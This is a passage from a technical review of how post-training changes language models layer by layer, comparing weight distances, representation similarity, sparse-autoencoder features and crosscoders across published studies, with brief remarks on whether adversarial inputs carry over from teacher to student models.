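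### Weight changes in language models

Developers of language models often publish both a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and an instruct model, which they have trained further to follow instructions. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, measured the relative weight distance between eight such pairs, averaged over the weight matrices in each block. Six of them show the range:

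| Model | Mean relative change | Range across blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | 0.004–0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.049 | 0.04–0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | 0.12–0.17 |

The early blocks did not consistently change least. In Llama-3.2-1B, the first and last blocks changed most. In Gemma-2-2B, the middle blocks changed most and the late blocks least. A separate chart shows changes as low as 0.022 in Gemma's late blocks, below the range in the table. In several other models, all blocks changed by similar amounts.

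How much a layer changes seems to depend more on the developer's training method than on the layer's depth. Mistral's 2023 instruct model differed from its base by 0.140 on average, 23 times as much as the 2024 version in the table did.

Wang also reports that the cosine similarity between base and instruct weights was about 0.99 or higher in every pair. That sounds like almost no change, but cosine similarity is insensitive to small differences. For two sets of weights of equal size, the relative distance is

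√(2 − 2 cos),

so a cosine of 0.99 still allows a change of 14%.

Continued pretraining, in which developers train a base model further on a large collection of code or mathematics, changed the weights far more. In four Qwen2.5 models, the average cosine similarity to the base fell to between 0.53 and 0.75. For two of these models, Wang mixed the base model's version of one block at a time back in. Mixing in the first block did the most damage in both, raising the prediction error by up to 9.09 nats in the code model, which makes the correct next token about 8,900 times less likely on a geometric average. An attacker would therefore be badly wrong to assume that the code model's first block works like the teacher's. In four ordinary instruct models, the same test raised the error by at most 0.0062 nats for any block.

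Two other comparisons agree better with the convolutional results. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, along with Mistral-7B. In the largest model, the CKA between base and fine-tuned representations stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion model themselves, its weight distance rose from about 0.05 in early layers to over 0.10 in the last. These distances are absolute, but the matrices have the same shapes in every layer, so layer size can't explain the rise, though it could in ResNet-50. However, the distances cover only the attention weights, not the MLPs.

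Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained 1,070 students from 12 base models. Weights again changed more in layers closer to the output. The number of dimensions the representations effectively used barely changed in the lower half of the network but increased from about 60% of the way up. Changes around that depth were also most closely associated with gains in accuracy.

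Zhao and colleagues suggest that early layers change less because gradients shrink as they pass back from the output. This explanation is uncertain, because optimizers such as Adam largely compensate for small gradients, and Wang found that depth predicted the changes in Gemma-2-2B better than gradient size did.

A distant task may change even the first layer. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports the largest changes in the embedding table and the output matrix, followed by MLP weights in the middle and late blocks. But these are absolute distances, which tend to be greater for larger matrices, and an embedding table is usually much larger than any matrix inside a block. The same bias that made the small early convolutions look stable in Ban and Dong's chart would make the first layer look changed here.

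Weight distance is ambiguous in transformers for the same reason as in networks with batch normalization. Wang rescaled the normalization weights in one block and adjusted the next weights so that the block still computed the same function. In three models, this made the measured distance between the attention weights of the base and instruct versions 7 to 23 times as large.

### Features inside language models

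Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, looked for changes that whole-representation scores might hide. The teacher was Gemma 3 1B, an instruct model with 26 layers, and Chopra fine-tuned all its weights on four tasks separately. A sparse autoencoder then broke each layer's output down into a few active features from a dictionary of 262,144. Google had trained the autoencoders on the teacher, and Chopra applied them unchanged to the students. The table gives cosine similarities between teacher and student, for the raw outputs and for the features:

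| Student's task | Outputs, layer 7 | Outputs, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Math problems | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

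The features changed most at layer 22 in every student. Between layers 7 and 13 there was no consistent order.

As with CKA, large components can dominate the comparison of raw outputs and hide changes in small ones. The feature scores may instead overstate change, because a feature counts as zero until it passes a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a feature that drops from 1.05 to 0.95 then counts as zero. Some of the change in the table may come from small changes like this that cross the threshold.

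Chopra argues that safety training affects earlier layers more than other training does, based on which features were switched on or off by small shifts. The similarity scores don't clearly support this, because at layer 7 the student trained to refuse harmful requests had features slightly closer to the teacher's than the inference and math students did.

Another way to compare two models is with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to compare Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. With a standard crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the chat model because they had no direction in the base model. Most of them were in fact present in the base model too, but the training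 method had pushed their base-model directions to zero or represented them through other features. A different training method largely avoided the problem.

According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), crosscoders favor features that both models share, so they may also overlook the small but influential changes that come from fine-tuning on a narrow task. A high proportion of shared features is therefore weak evidence that a student has stayed the same. Minder and colleagues examined only a middle layer, and the earliest layer in Chopra's experiment was the seventh, so neither study shows what happens to features in a language model's first few layers.

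### Agreement with the convolutional results

Early representations usually stay closer to the teacher's than late ones do, in transformers as in convolutional networks. ELECTRA is a partial exception. Early layers can also be frozen with little loss of accuracy, though the BERT evidence comes from an easy task.

Early weights change least during fine-tuning in some language models but not in others, such as Llama-3.2-1B. The size of the change varies so much with the training method that it can't be predicted from the architecture alone.

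These studies lack the controls that made the convolutional results easier to interpret. None of them compared a student's layers with those of a transformer fine-tuned on random labels, or checked whether early layers also stay close to their starting weights when those weights are random. So it is unclear how much of the early layers' stability comes from useful features in the teacher.

Attacks on fine-tuned vision transformers gave conflicting results on whether inputs carry over, and the models' most vulnerable layer depended on pretraining. On language models, a December 2025 study found that a pretrained model's internal representations predict which adversarial prompts still work after fine-tuning. But none of the layer-by-layer comparisons of language models followed a matched input from teacher to student. Results from images may be a poor guide to language models, because pixels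 can be changed slightly, but text only by whole tokens.
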